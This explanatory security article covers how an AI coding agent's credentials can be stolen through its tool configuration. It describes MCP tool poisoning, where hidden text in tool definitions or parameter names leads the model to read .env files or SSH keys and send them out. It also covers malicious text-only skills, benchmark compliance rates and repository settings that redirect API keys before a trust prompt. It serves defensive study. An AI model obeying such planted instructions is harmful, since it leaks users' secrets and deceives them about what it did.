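# Protecting an AI agent's credentials when its tool configuration is the target

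## How an agent, its tools and its credentials fit together

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools and act on the results. The tools search code, open tickets, query databases or send mail, and most of them need a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows an outside service on whose authority a request is made. An agent that does much useful work therefore has access to many credentials. An attacker can sometimes get them without altering the agent's code, by changing the text that describes a tool or the settings that determine which tools the program starts and where it sends their traffic.

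The program around the model is the client. Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and the code editor Cursor are two examples. Many clients reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard dating from late 2024. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. At the other end of the connection is a tool server, which may be a process on the user's own machine or a service somewhere on the internet. (In the Model Context Protocol architecture overview the whole program is a "host", and "client" means the part of it that holds one connection to one server. The protocol's message diagrams show only a client between the model and the server, and that simpler usage is enough for most purposes.)

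The tool configuration influences how the agent, its tools and its credentials work together. It consists of tool definitions and client settings. The model reads the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and parameters. The client reads the settings, which are files that list the servers to start, the addresses to use and the approvals the user has already given.

### Three connections on one laptop

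Take an invented case. A developer at a small online shop runs a coding agent on her laptop, with three connections.

The company behind her ticket tracker runs a remote tool server. She signed in to it once through her browser with OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for her at a service without giving it her password. Her code host, the service that stores the shop's source code, also runs a remote tool server. For that one, she instead generated a personal access token, a long string that works like a password, and pasted it into the client's settings file. The shop's database has a local tool server, a small program on the laptop. It reads the database password from a file named .env in the project folder, as the shop's own code does.

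All three methods meet ordinary standards of care. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on malicious tools, describes a .env file as a common place for an agent's credentials, and the makers of the major clients document all three.

### The path of one tool call

The developer asks how many orders failed yesterday. Answering takes one call to the database tool, and that call passes through six places where a secret can be stored or transmitted.

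Claude Code keeps a user's private server entries in a settings file in the home directory and a team's shared entries in a file named .mcp.json at the root of the project, which Anthropic recommends checking into version control so that everyone gets the same tools. Cursor has a similar pair of files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a file called config.toml, according to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*. An entry for a local server gives a command to run, its arguments and its environment variables, while an entry for a remote server gives an address and any headers to send there. Nearly all of these fields can contain secrets. Anthropic's example for GitHub passes a personal access token as a header, and its database example puts the connection string, which usually contains the password, among the launch arguments. Both Claude Code and Cursor also accept a reference to an environment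 variable in place of the value, so a team can share the file without sharing the secret.

Next, the client starts the server or contacts it. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams. The second place for a secret is an environment variable, a named value that a process receives at launch and that any code inside the process can read. In the example, the client loads the database password from .env into an environment variable as it starts the database server.

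The third place for a secret is a request header, which carries it to a remote server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires the client to put the token in a header of every HTTP request and never in the web address. The protocol's July 2026 revision made each request even more self-contained by removing the opening handshake and the session that followed it. Encryption protects the header in transit, but the machine at the configured address reads it in full. An attacker can therefore capture the token by changing that address in the client settings, which is called redirection.

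Once connected, the client requests the server's list of tools by sending a tools/list message. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool definition has a unique name, a plain-language description and a schema for the parameters, plus optional fields such as a display title, icons and notes on the tool's behaviour. The database server might return a tool named query_orders, with a sentence on what it does and a single text parameter for the query. The server supplies the whole definition. It can also change the list later and send a notification, which prompts the client to fetch the new version.

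The client then puts the definitions into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. According to *MCP Tools*, an analysis by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the security company Elastic, the model usually receives the user's question together with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. Claude Code by default instead has the model search for tools when it needs them. Either way, the client merges the tools of all its servers into one collection, so text from the ticket tracker's server can end up beside text about the database.

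The context is the fourth place. The design doesn't require a secret to be there, but one gets in if the model opens the .env file while looking for a bug, or if a tool returns a configuration dump that includes a key. The secret is then text like any other, and if the model runs on a provider's machines, the secret has left the laptop.

To answer the developer, the model writes a tool call: the name query_orders and an argument containing the database query. Tool parameters are the fifth place a credential can end up, because the model can compose an argument from anything in its context. A password doesn't belong in an argument, but the protocol handles it as text, just like a query. Tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition, can exploit this by telling the model to include a credential. A definition can also mark a parameter so that the client copies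 its value into an HTTP header, which helps network equipment route the request. The Model Context Protocol specification advises server developers against marking passwords, keys or tokens this way, since machines along the route can read such headers.

Before sending the call, the client may ask the user to approve it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the inputs first. According to Cursor's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, approval is the default. This may add little protection, because Beretta and colleagues observe that users sometimes accept calls to many tools automatically, without checking definitions, inputs or outputs.

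The client now sends the request, a `tools/call` message, to the database's tool server. The tool server reads the password from its environment, logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the count. The client adds the result to the context, and the model turns it into a sentence for the developer. The model had to request the right query, but only the tool server needed the password. Much of a defender's later work is preserving this separation.

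Logs are the sixth place, and the easiest to forget. A local server may write diagnostic messages to its error stream, and the client may capture them. Cursor, for example, logs server starts, tool calls and errors. If a server logs the arguments it receives, a secret passed briefly as a parameter may remain in a file for months. According to the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, attackers may target tokens in client storage and in server caches and logs, and requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them.

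### Local servers, remote servers and their credentials

The protocol makes authorization optional for both local and remote servers. A remote server that supports it should follow the OAuth rules, while a local server should take its credentials from its environment. A local server runs commands on the user's own machine and can usually read the user's files. Beretta and colleagues write that the main concern with a remote server is access to data rather than control of the machine.

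The credentials themselves come in a few kinds.

A static key is an API key or personal access token that stays valid until someone revokes it or a distant expiry date passes. People like static keys because they need no browser and no renewal. A static key is normally a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it. A thief with a copy can do anything the owner can do with it, from any machine, for as long as the key lasts.

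An access token is the short-lived token that an OAuth client sends with each request. To get one, the client first contacts the tool server without a token. The server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorization server, which issues tokens. The client opens a browser there, the user signs in and approves access, and the browser returns a one-time code that the client exchanges for the token. The client must name the tool server both when it requests the code and when it exchanges it. That tool server becomes the token's audience and must reject tokens meant for other servers. An access token is usually also a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires.

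Along with the access token, the client may receive a longer-lived refresh token. The client sends the refresh token to the authorization server to get a new access token, and never needs to send it to the tool server. Cursor and Claude Code both renew access this way, without involving the user. A refresh token is often more useful to a thief than an access token because it can be used to get new access tokens repeatedly.

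A scope is the set of actions and resources that a token permits. One token may allow a client to read files and another to write them. If the client attempts something outside its scope, the server should refuse and name the scope the operation needs. The client can then ask the user for a wider grant. A server may also tailor its list of tools to the caller's scopes. Static keys can also have limits. For instance, GitHub's fine-grained tokens cover only the repositories their owner selects.

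For the developer at the online shop, this gives the following picture.

| Connection | Credential | Where it rests | How it travels | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tracker (remote) | Access token and refresh token | The client's credential store | Access token in a header to the tracker's tool server; refresh token to the authorization server only | Access token after an hour; refresh token on sign-out with revocation or after long disuse |
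| Code host (remote) | Static key | The settings file, as plain text | In a header to the code host's tool server | On revocation, or in a year's time |
| Database (local) | Password | The .env file in the project folder | In an environment variable to the local server, then in the database login | When someone changes it |

### What counts as configuration

An attack on an agent's configuration leaves the client's program files and the model's weights unchanged, so a checksum of either would still match. The attack changes the text they take in, either a description that the model reads or an address, command or approval that the client reads. The software then works as designed, but with the wrong inputs.

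Attackers who target the tool configuration start with different amounts of power. Some own a tool server and can write anything in its definitions, even after the user has approved them. Others get the victim to run a program once, perhaps an installer bundled with a software package, and that program edits a settings file and exits. A colleague with permission to commit to the shop's repository could change the shared settings without running anything on the developer's laptop.

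An edited entry for a local server can bring new code onto the machine, because the entry contains a command that the client runs. This still counts as a configuration attack, since the attacker got in by changing a line in a settings file and the client launched the program as part of its normal work. A defender who checks only the client's integrity would miss it.

A tool can also steal secrets through its own code. The model then only has to call the tool, and the description can be entirely innocent. Hu and colleagues used language models to write 1,300 stand-alone malicious tools, and hid the same kinds of code in 5,727 real ones. The code covered 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including searching the .env file for credentials. The detectors they tried, from the general malware service VirusTotal to scanners made for agent tools, missed many of these tools and also raised false alarms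 about harmless ones.

A poisoned definition can instead get the model to fetch the secret and hand it over, while the function itself does nothing suspicious. Hu and colleagues also explain that an attacker would want the model's help because a tool normally receives neither the user's request nor other tools' results unless the model passes them as arguments. A tool on the developer's laptop could still read her files, but the ticket tracker's server runs on another machine, so it cannot open her .env file and can get the database password only if the agent sends it.

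### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage an accident or error can cause, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege. The paper compares the principle to the military rule of "need to know". The protocol's authorization rules apply it to scopes by recommending that clients request only those they need. The developer's code-host key violates the principle if the key can delete repositories and the agent only ever opens pull requests.

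*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had authority from both the user and the operators, and it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened the file.

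If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file, the bills would have survived. But a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it, since the compiler needed permission to write there. Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a resource that carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, a user could pass the compiler only files that the user was entitled to write.

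An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, except that sentences, as well as file names, can misdirect it. It can read the .env file because it runs under the developer's account, and it can send text to the ticket tracker because the developer signed in there. Whoever writes the tracker's tool definitions has no right to the database password, but can include a sentence telling the agent to send it. If the model complies, the operating system allows the read because the developer's own program is reading the developer's own file, and the tracker accepts the call because it is valid and comes from a signed-in user.

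## How the text of a tool definition draws out a secret

In the online-shop example, a sentence in one of the ticket tracker's tool definitions could lead the agent to read the .env file and send its contents along with the next ticket search. This kind of attack is called tool poisoning, a name that comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), a post by the agent security company Invariant Labs.

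The attack works because a model has to take guidance from tool definitions to use tools at all. Legitimate definitions contain many instructions, such as which date format to use, which fields are required and which tool to call first. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subverting Tool Arguments* that the system's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls reach the model as a single sequence of text, with no strict boundary between instruction and description. A demand for a secret can therefore look to the model like another requirement of the tool.

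In a typical case, the client loads the poisoned definition when it connects to the server, but the definition has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request. The model picks a tool, and the poisoned text leads it to read a file first, which brings the file's contents into the context. The model then copies the secret from the file into a parameter of its tool call, and the client sends the call to the server. The server can still return a good answer, so the user sees a finished task.

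### Compliance, reach and a receiver

A secret leaks this way only if the model follows the instructions in the text, the agent can access the secret, and something outside the agent can receive it.

If the model doesn't comply with the poisoned text, the user gets an ordinary result and the secret isn't exposed. But a defender who relies on the model's judgement needs it to be right every time, because the text remains in the tool definition and the model will read it again in the next session, perhaps alongside a request that suits the attacker better.

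An agent can reveal a secret if the secret is already in its context or if it has a tool that can fetch it, such as a file reader or a shell. If only the database server's process could read the shop's password, the model could not send the password even if it fully complied with a request for it in the tracker's definition.

The secret's receiver is usually the attacker's own tool server, which gets every argument the model writes for its tools. It can also be a log the attacker can read, or a legitimate tool that sends data out, such as an email tool. Without a receiver, the model may read the secret into its context, but the attacker doesn't get it. The exposure is still worth cleaning up, since a copy may remain in a log or on the model provider's machines.

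### Two experiments with Cursor

Invariant Labs published two experiments in April 2025, both on Cursor. The company built a tool server offering a tool that added two numbers and also took a text parameter with a harmless name. The tool's description contained hidden instructions for the model to read two files, pass their contents in that parameter, and cover the theft with an explanation of the arithmetic. One file held Cursor's server settings, and the other held the user's private SSH key, which logs the user in to other machines.

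The agent read both files and sent them. The settings file may have been the more valuable of the two, because users commonly keep the credentials for their other tool servers in it. In April 2025, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than a summary with the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out part of the input, including the entire SSH key, so a careful user who opened it would still have approved the theft. In any client, approval protects a secret only if the dialog displays the full arguments.

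In the other experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server that again offered an addition tool. This time, the addition tool's description falsely stated that every message sent with the trusted server's email tool had to go to the attacker's address. The agent followed this rule even when the user had specified another recipient. The change appeared in the conversation log only in the arguments of the email tool call.

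Here the agent didn't need to call the malicious tool, because the client had put both servers' definitions into one context. The agent sent the data to a tool the user trusted, so a defender watching only the traffic to unfamiliar servers would have seen nothing odd. Invariant Labs adds that a server can change its tool definitions in this way after the user has approved them.

Both experiments are demonstrations. They prove that the attack could work on a popular client, and they say nothing about how often it would.

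### When the name of a parameter is enough

The hidden instructions turned out to be unnecessary. *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* (Pearcy, May 2025) describes tests at the security company HiddenLayer with the Claude desktop program and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Pearcy also used an addition tool, described only as adding two numbers. He gave it an extra parameter that the addition didn't use, and varied the parameter's name.

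The parameter's name determined what the model put in it. When the name referred to the conversation history, the model filled in everything it and the user had written up to that point. When the name referred to earlier tool calls, the model filled in their inputs and outputs, including those of tools on other servers. Pearcy also obtained the list of available tools and the model's name, reasoning and system prompt (the standing instructions from the client's maker). The server could then send the values to an outside website with one more line of code.

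A model uses a parameter's name to determine what to put in it. This is why it puts a database query into the one parameter of query_orders, and it treated Pearcy's parameter names the same way.

A tool definition can expose any secret in the agent's context, however it got there. Suppose a developer asks her agent in the morning why a database login fails, and a tool prints the connection string, including the password. In the afternoon, she asks the agent to search for a ticket. If the tracker's search tool has a parameter whose name refers to past tool results, the model may copy the morning's output into it. A rule against reading .env would not prevent this, because the agent opens no file during the search, and someone reviewing the tool's description for suspicious sentences would find none.

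Pearcy writes that the client didn't always respond the same way and that finding names that worked took persistence, but he gives no success rates. He did check that the model wasn't inventing its answers, and the reasoning he extracted closely matched the reasoning that Claude displayed. He recommends, among other things, that clients refuse to run tools with unused parameters. This is hard to apply to a remote server, because the client can't see the server's code and so can't tell which parameters it uses.

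Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, tried a related trick on more models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. They put the definition of a non-existent function in the user's message and asked the model to call it. All of these models put their system prompts into the parameter named for the system prompt. Claude is evidently not the only model that fills in whatever a parameter's name suggests. But the attacker here would have to be the user, and the test extracted system prompts rather than credentials, so it adds little evidence about the threat from a malicious server.

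Conversations are valuable to attackers because they can contain credentials. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* describes a tool definition that instructed the model to forward the entire conversation, including tool results, once a common polite phrase appeared. The security company notes that many users paste API keys, tokens and database passwords into a chat while troubleshooting, and that some tool servers even prompt them to. An attacker could replace the polite phrase with a pattern, such as the format of a cloud provider's keys, so that the tool acts only when credentials appear.

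### How often models comply

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large measurement of these attacks in *MCPTox*. They used language models to write 1,348 poisoned test cases based on 45 real tool servers with 353 tools, then checked the cases by hand. In each case, the model being tested received a server's real tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model wrote a call to one of the real tools that carried out the poisoned instructions, for example reading an SSH key before creating a file.

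The attacks' average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and was 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks that only changed a parameter in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that got the model to make a different call succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the function the poisoned tool supposedly offered, and 26.7% when the tool's text was presented as a background rule.

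Wang and colleagues also took malicious commands from an older test, which had placed them in tool results, and put them in tool definitions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these commands succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for text written for tool definitions. A bare command in a definition gives the model no occasion to act on it. A model's score on prompt injection in general, meaning hidden instructions in any material it reads, is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a poisoned definition.

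These rates measure only compliance, so a model that called for the SSH key counted as a success even though the key had not yet been sent anywhere. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to real damage in *When the Manual Lies*. They ran 32 poisoned tools in isolated containers through the client Cline, five times for each of eight models, and counted an attack only if it left physical traces such as a new file or an entry in a server's log. Average success ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. Every model also completed more than 90% of the users' requests, so a user would rarely have noticed the attack. Poisoning a tool the agent already had succeeded 95.2% of the time, against 82.8% for adding a new one. The models are old by now, and Claude 4 Sonnet is among the newest.

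How a test counts success can matter as much as which models it tests. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own experiment with four small models and found that their grading program defined a successful attack partly by whether the tool was poisoned. Harmless behaviour that counted as benign with a clean tool therefore counted as an attack with a poisoned one. After correction, 58 recorded attacks or attempts turned out to be authorised work, leaving three verified transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 test runs also contained just 180 distinct requests. Ahmed and Abbas fixed the grading by basing it only on what the agent did and withholding which tools were poisoned. The container traces that Liu, Tang and colleagues used are a fairly good guard against this error.

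For newer models there are three sets of figures, and each measures something slightly different.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents and counted how often the agent called the malicious tool, whatever happened afterwards. When the tool's description contained planted instructions, GPT-5.4 called it 78% of the time, Gemini 2.5 62% and Claude Opus 38%. With a different, longer description, the rates were 35%, 72% and 0%, so the wording evidently mattered as much as the model.

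Dai and colleagues set the attacker a harder test, in which the model had to call the attacker's tool with a value the attacker chose, and the tool's description had to get past five filters. They used an automated method to refine each description against a model, then tested the results on unseen requests. On tasks taken from MCPTox, the attack succeeded 62.7% of the time with GPT-5.6-Luna, 65.3% with Muse-Glimmer-30B and 72.0% with Qwen3.8-27B. Success rates for the same models were between 72% and 100% on two other sets, but those sets are so small that one task shifts the score by about six points. The MCPTox rates were lower because users in those tasks had named the exact file or address they wanted, and the poisoned text had to override them. An attacker could, for example, replace the path of a report with the path of a private key. The key would then be in the context, and a further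 call would be needed to send it to the attacker.

All three are fairly small models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports figures for larger ones, though for prompt injection in general. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Dai and colleagues tested, was 43.9%, the worst in this comparison. Their high rates for Luna therefore probably overstate the danger to someone running Opus 5. It is hard to say by how much, because attacks carried over so badly between tool results and tool definitions in MCPTox.

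### Skills that contain only text

Agents also load skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other files for particular kinds of task. A skill isn't a tool definition, but the model accepts its instructions just as uncritically. In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote malicious skills that contained no code. The text, worded like company policy, described a routine that amounted to collecting secrets and sending them away, and the agent wrote and ran the code to do it.

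The researchers combined 12 such skills with 50 ordinary programming tasks into 600 cases, and ran them with three models in the agent programs OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. Half the skills targeted secrets in environment variables. A leak counted as full only if the researchers' own server, standing in for the attacker's, received exactly the targeted secrets, so this test covers compliance, reach and a receiver together. The rate of full leaks ranged from 28.0% with MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw to 77.7% with GPT-5.4 mini in Codex. In Claude Code, it ranged from 37.7% to 43.7% across the three models.

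An agent can read keys stored in environment variables if its own process has those variables. Developers store keys there to keep them out of the source code, which is standard advice. Real losses would depend on whether users install the skill and whether a company firewall stops the outgoing request, but the study began with the skill already installed, and its containers had no such firewall.

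### Do more capable models comply more often?

Wang and colleagues write that more capable models are often more susceptible to poisoned tool definitions, and Liu, Tang and colleagues describe a "Paradox of Capability". Liu, Hu and colleagues make a similar claim about heavily aligned models, those with the most training to behave as their makers intend. The argument is plausible because an agent is useful for following detailed instructions faithfully, and a poisoned definition is a detailed instruction.

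The best evidence for it comes from Qwen3, because users can switch that model's reasoning on and off. These are its average success rates in MCPTox:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b-a22b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made models of every size more vulnerable, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Vulnerability showed no clear pattern by size, either within this family or across makers. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, and the largest did better than the 32-billion one. Microsoft's comparatively small Phi-4 complied in 70.2% of cases, about twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

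In Liu, Tang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B had the lowest overall attack success rate, but it complied with 98% of attacks that sought sensitive information, compared with 82% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Its overall rate was low mainly because it often failed to carry out attacks that required running commands, only 15% of which succeeded. Reading a file and copying its contents into a parameter is easy enough for a weak model.

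In the skills study, GPT-5.4 mini leaked the full secrets in 62.1% of cases on average and MiniMax-M2.7 in only 36.0%, which Liu, Hu and colleagues take as support for their claim. But they also recorded partial leaks, in which the agent contacted the attacker's server but sent only harmless or incomplete data. With these included, the totals are 82.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 84.6% for MiniMax-M2.7, so both models followed the skill about equally often. MiniMax-M2.7 more often failed to send the full secrets, in some cases because it misunderstood the vague text, though the researchers think safety training may also have played a part. When the aim was instead to run an attacker's code, MiniMax-M2.7 was more vulnerable, at 64.4% against 30.6%.

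The order is reversed in the 2026 figures on prompt injection in general. Sol, the most capable variant of GPT-5.6, is the hardest to attack, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%.

Capability seems to have a limited effect on susceptibility. Very weak models are safe from some attacks only because they can't carry out a complicated hidden instruction. Beyond that, the maker's training against such instructions probably matters more than the model's general capability, so a team choosing a model can't assume that a higher-ranked one is either more or less susceptible.

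### Refusals and filters

When attacks failed in MCPTox, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text, and rarely because it recognized the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counted these as failures because a call to an unfamiliar tool is conspicuous, but on a real system that call might have sent the attacker whatever its arguments contained.

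Liu, Tang and colleagues saw refusals, mostly from Claude models, which in some runs reasoned that collecting an SSH key had nothing to do with the user's request. Claude and DeepSeek models also sometimes noticed the damage afterwards and repaired it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Such repairs don't help much with leaked credentials, because an agent can't take back a key it has sent.

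Crude wording can make an attack less likely to succeed. When Wang and colleagues marked the poisoned text as important, the success rate of parameter tampering against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. A different attention-getting phrase raised the rate slightly, from 47.7% to 53.7%.

Filters also respond to obvious wording. Dai and colleagues tested five, including commercial scanners from Cisco and Snyk, on three simple attacks built from stock phrases, and every description triggered at least one filter. No single filter was enough. MCP-Shield caught all the descriptions of one type and at most 11% of the other two, while PromptGuard 2 did nearly the reverse. Each filter wrongly flagged at most 1.3% of harmless descriptions. Combining several filters therefore has little downside, and it is worthwhile against careless attackers because, without filters, the same crude attacks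 worked on Qwen3.8-27B in more than 70% of the MCPTox tasks.

The five filters together caught 18.7% of the refined descriptions on the MCPTox tasks and none on the two smaller sets. Neither scanner in the study of text-only skills flagged any of the original 12, although the same scanners caught between 62% and 99.8% of malicious skills that contained code. A filter that looks for code or openly hostile phrases will miss a paragraph that reads like company policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues tried a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.8%.

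Training a model to resist injected instructions helped somewhat more against ordinary attacks than against the refined ones. The refined descriptions still succeeded in 56.0% and 59.5% of the MCPTox tasks against two Llama models with such training, from Meta's SecAlign project. Dai and colleagues also tested the five filters together with three defences that work while the agent is running. On Qwen3.8-27B, this combination reduced the attack success rate on the MCPTox tasks from 88.0% to 50.7%.

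## How changed settings send a secret to the wrong place

Filters and better training can't stop redirection, because they only work against attacks that need the model's cooperation. The client looks up the address and attaches the credential itself, so the model never sees the credential or decides anything about it.

The client checks that the server holds a certificate for the address in the settings, but an attacker can easily get a genuine certificate for their own address. The attacker can also run a proxy, a server that forwards each request to the real service and returns the real answer, so the user's work continues as usual.

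The developer at the online shop uses two remote tool servers, but her client also connects to the company that runs the model, which is easy to forget. The client logs in there with an API key or with a token it received when she signed in. In Claude Code, a setting named ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL determines where these requests go, and organisations have good reasons to change it. The US Department of Energy's guide *CLAUDE CODE* (2026) shows users how to set it for a project so that their requests go to the organisation's own gateway. An unfamiliar address in that setting can therefore be legitimate, which makes a malicious one harder to spot.

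### A key sent before the user could answer

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a repository could change this address for anyone who opened it. Besides .mcp.json, a repository can contain a second shared settings file, .claude/settings.json, which can set environment variables, including ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL.

The two researchers, from the security company Check Point, pointed the setting at a proxy on their own machine and started Claude Code in the project folder. When a user first opens a folder, Claude Code shows a trust prompt asking whether they trust its files. Claude Code sent several requests before the researchers could answer the prompt. Each request included their full API key in a header, in readable form. The requests also seemed to include file names from the repository and recent commit messages.

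To exploit this, an attacker only had to put a different address in a repository's settings file and get a developer to clone the repository and start Claude Code in it. The client applied the folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the key could still be exposed even if the developer read the prompt and declined.

Check Point reported the flaw to Anthropic on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. Anthropic published it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-21852 on 21 January 2026. Check Point released its findings on 25 February. Since version 2.0.65, Claude Code waits for the user to accept the prompt before sending any API requests. Clients that update automatically had the fix before the January notice, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), but anyone who updates by hand had to install it.

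### What the stolen key opened

A thief could use the key to run Claude at the victim's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a worse risk in workspaces, which Anthropic provides so that teams can organise their keys and share resources. Files belong to the workspace, not to the key that uploaded them, so a thief with one developer's key can also access files that colleagues uploaded there.

The researchers got around a rule that seemed to limit the damage. Anthropic's service lets people download only files that Claude has produced with its code execution tool, not files that were uploaded. In a test workspace with two keys, the researchers asked Claude to copy an uploaded file with that tool. The service treated the copy as Claude's output and let them download it, and its contents were identical to the original.

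Donenfeld and Vanunu think the rule was a design choice, not a security boundary, because a person who can upload a file usually has the original. That reasoning doesn't hold for a thief, who has none of the originals. A thief who stole the key when one developer opened a repository could read every file in the whole team's workspace, delete files, add new ones, fill the 100 GB of storage, or use up the account's credit until the service stopped.

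### Why the severity scores differ

Security teams often decide what to patch first by a flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CVE-2026-21852 has two scores. GitHub, which hosts Anthropic's advisory, rates the flaw 5.3 in the official record, and The Hacker News gives the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, or "high", as Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) shows.

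The scores come from different versions of the scoring system, 4.0 for GitHub and 3.1 for the database, but the raters also disagreed about the facts. GitHub's raters assumed that the user plays a passive part in the attack and that the loss of data is low, while the database's raters assumed that the user does nothing and that the loss of confidentiality is high. GitHub's raters seem right about the user, who has to start Claude Code in the repository, but they seem to have underrated the loss, since the attacker gets the entire key.

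Neither score reflects much of the risk to the shared workspace. The database's rating records no effect on the integrity or availability of data, although the stolen key let Donenfeld and Vanunu change and delete files. A CVSS score describes the flaw in the client, but the damage depends on what the leaked credential permits. The flaw is therefore more serious for a team whose workspace holds customer records than for a lone developer whose workspace is empty.

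MITRE's record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation. CISA made the assessment on the day Anthropic published the flaw, so it is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw in the months before.

### Settings that start commands

Donenfeld and Vanunu had already reported two other flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's settings run commands on the developer's machine. News reports often group all three flaws together, but these two don't involve redirection.

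The first flaw concerned hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Teams use them, for example, to tidy code after each edit. The researchers put a hook that opened the calculator in a repository's settings file. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files with the user's permission, so the researchers expected it to ask again before running anything. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the prompt. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

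The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a repository approve its own MCP servers. By then, Claude Code warned users about the commands in a repository's .mcp.json file. But two settings can approve servers in advance, and the repository's settings file could include them. With either setting in place, the command ran before the user could read the warning. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval regardless of those settings.

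| Flaw | Effect of the repository's settings | Timing | Reported | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks (no CVE number) | Ran a command | After the user accepted the trust prompt, with no further question | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 (version 1.0.87) | 8.7 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Started a local tool server | Before the user could answer | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 (version 1.0.111) | 8.7 |
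| CVE-2026-21852 | Sent API requests to another address | Before the user could answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 (version 2.0.65) | 5.3 or 7.5 |

The dates are Check Point's. The Hacker News, which lists the versions, places each fix in the following month.

The higher scores make sense because a command can reach every secret in the developer's files, while a changed address gives away only the credential for that one connection. But a defender may be more likely to catch the command, because it starts a new process that security software can inspect. A redirection involves only the client, which makes the same kind of request as always.

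### What the fix left open

Anthropic's fix put the trust prompt before the first request, so it protects users only when the prompt appears and they decline. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) describes two situations in which no prompt appears. If the user has already trusted a folder, a changed settings file there takes effect without a new prompt. Claude Code's scripted mode, which people use in automated jobs, has no trust prompt.

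Backslash Security tested six versions of Claude Code between 8 and 27 July 2026, and all of them sent the credential to the changed address. In an ordinary session with version 2.1.220, a settings file in a trusted repository alone caused Claude Code to send three requests with the user's sign-in token to the company's test server. In scripted mode, the same thing happened in an isolated container and a folder that Claude Code had never opened. An attacker can therefore get the token through a small change merged into a repository that the victim trusted weeks ago, without luring the victim to an unfamiliar one.

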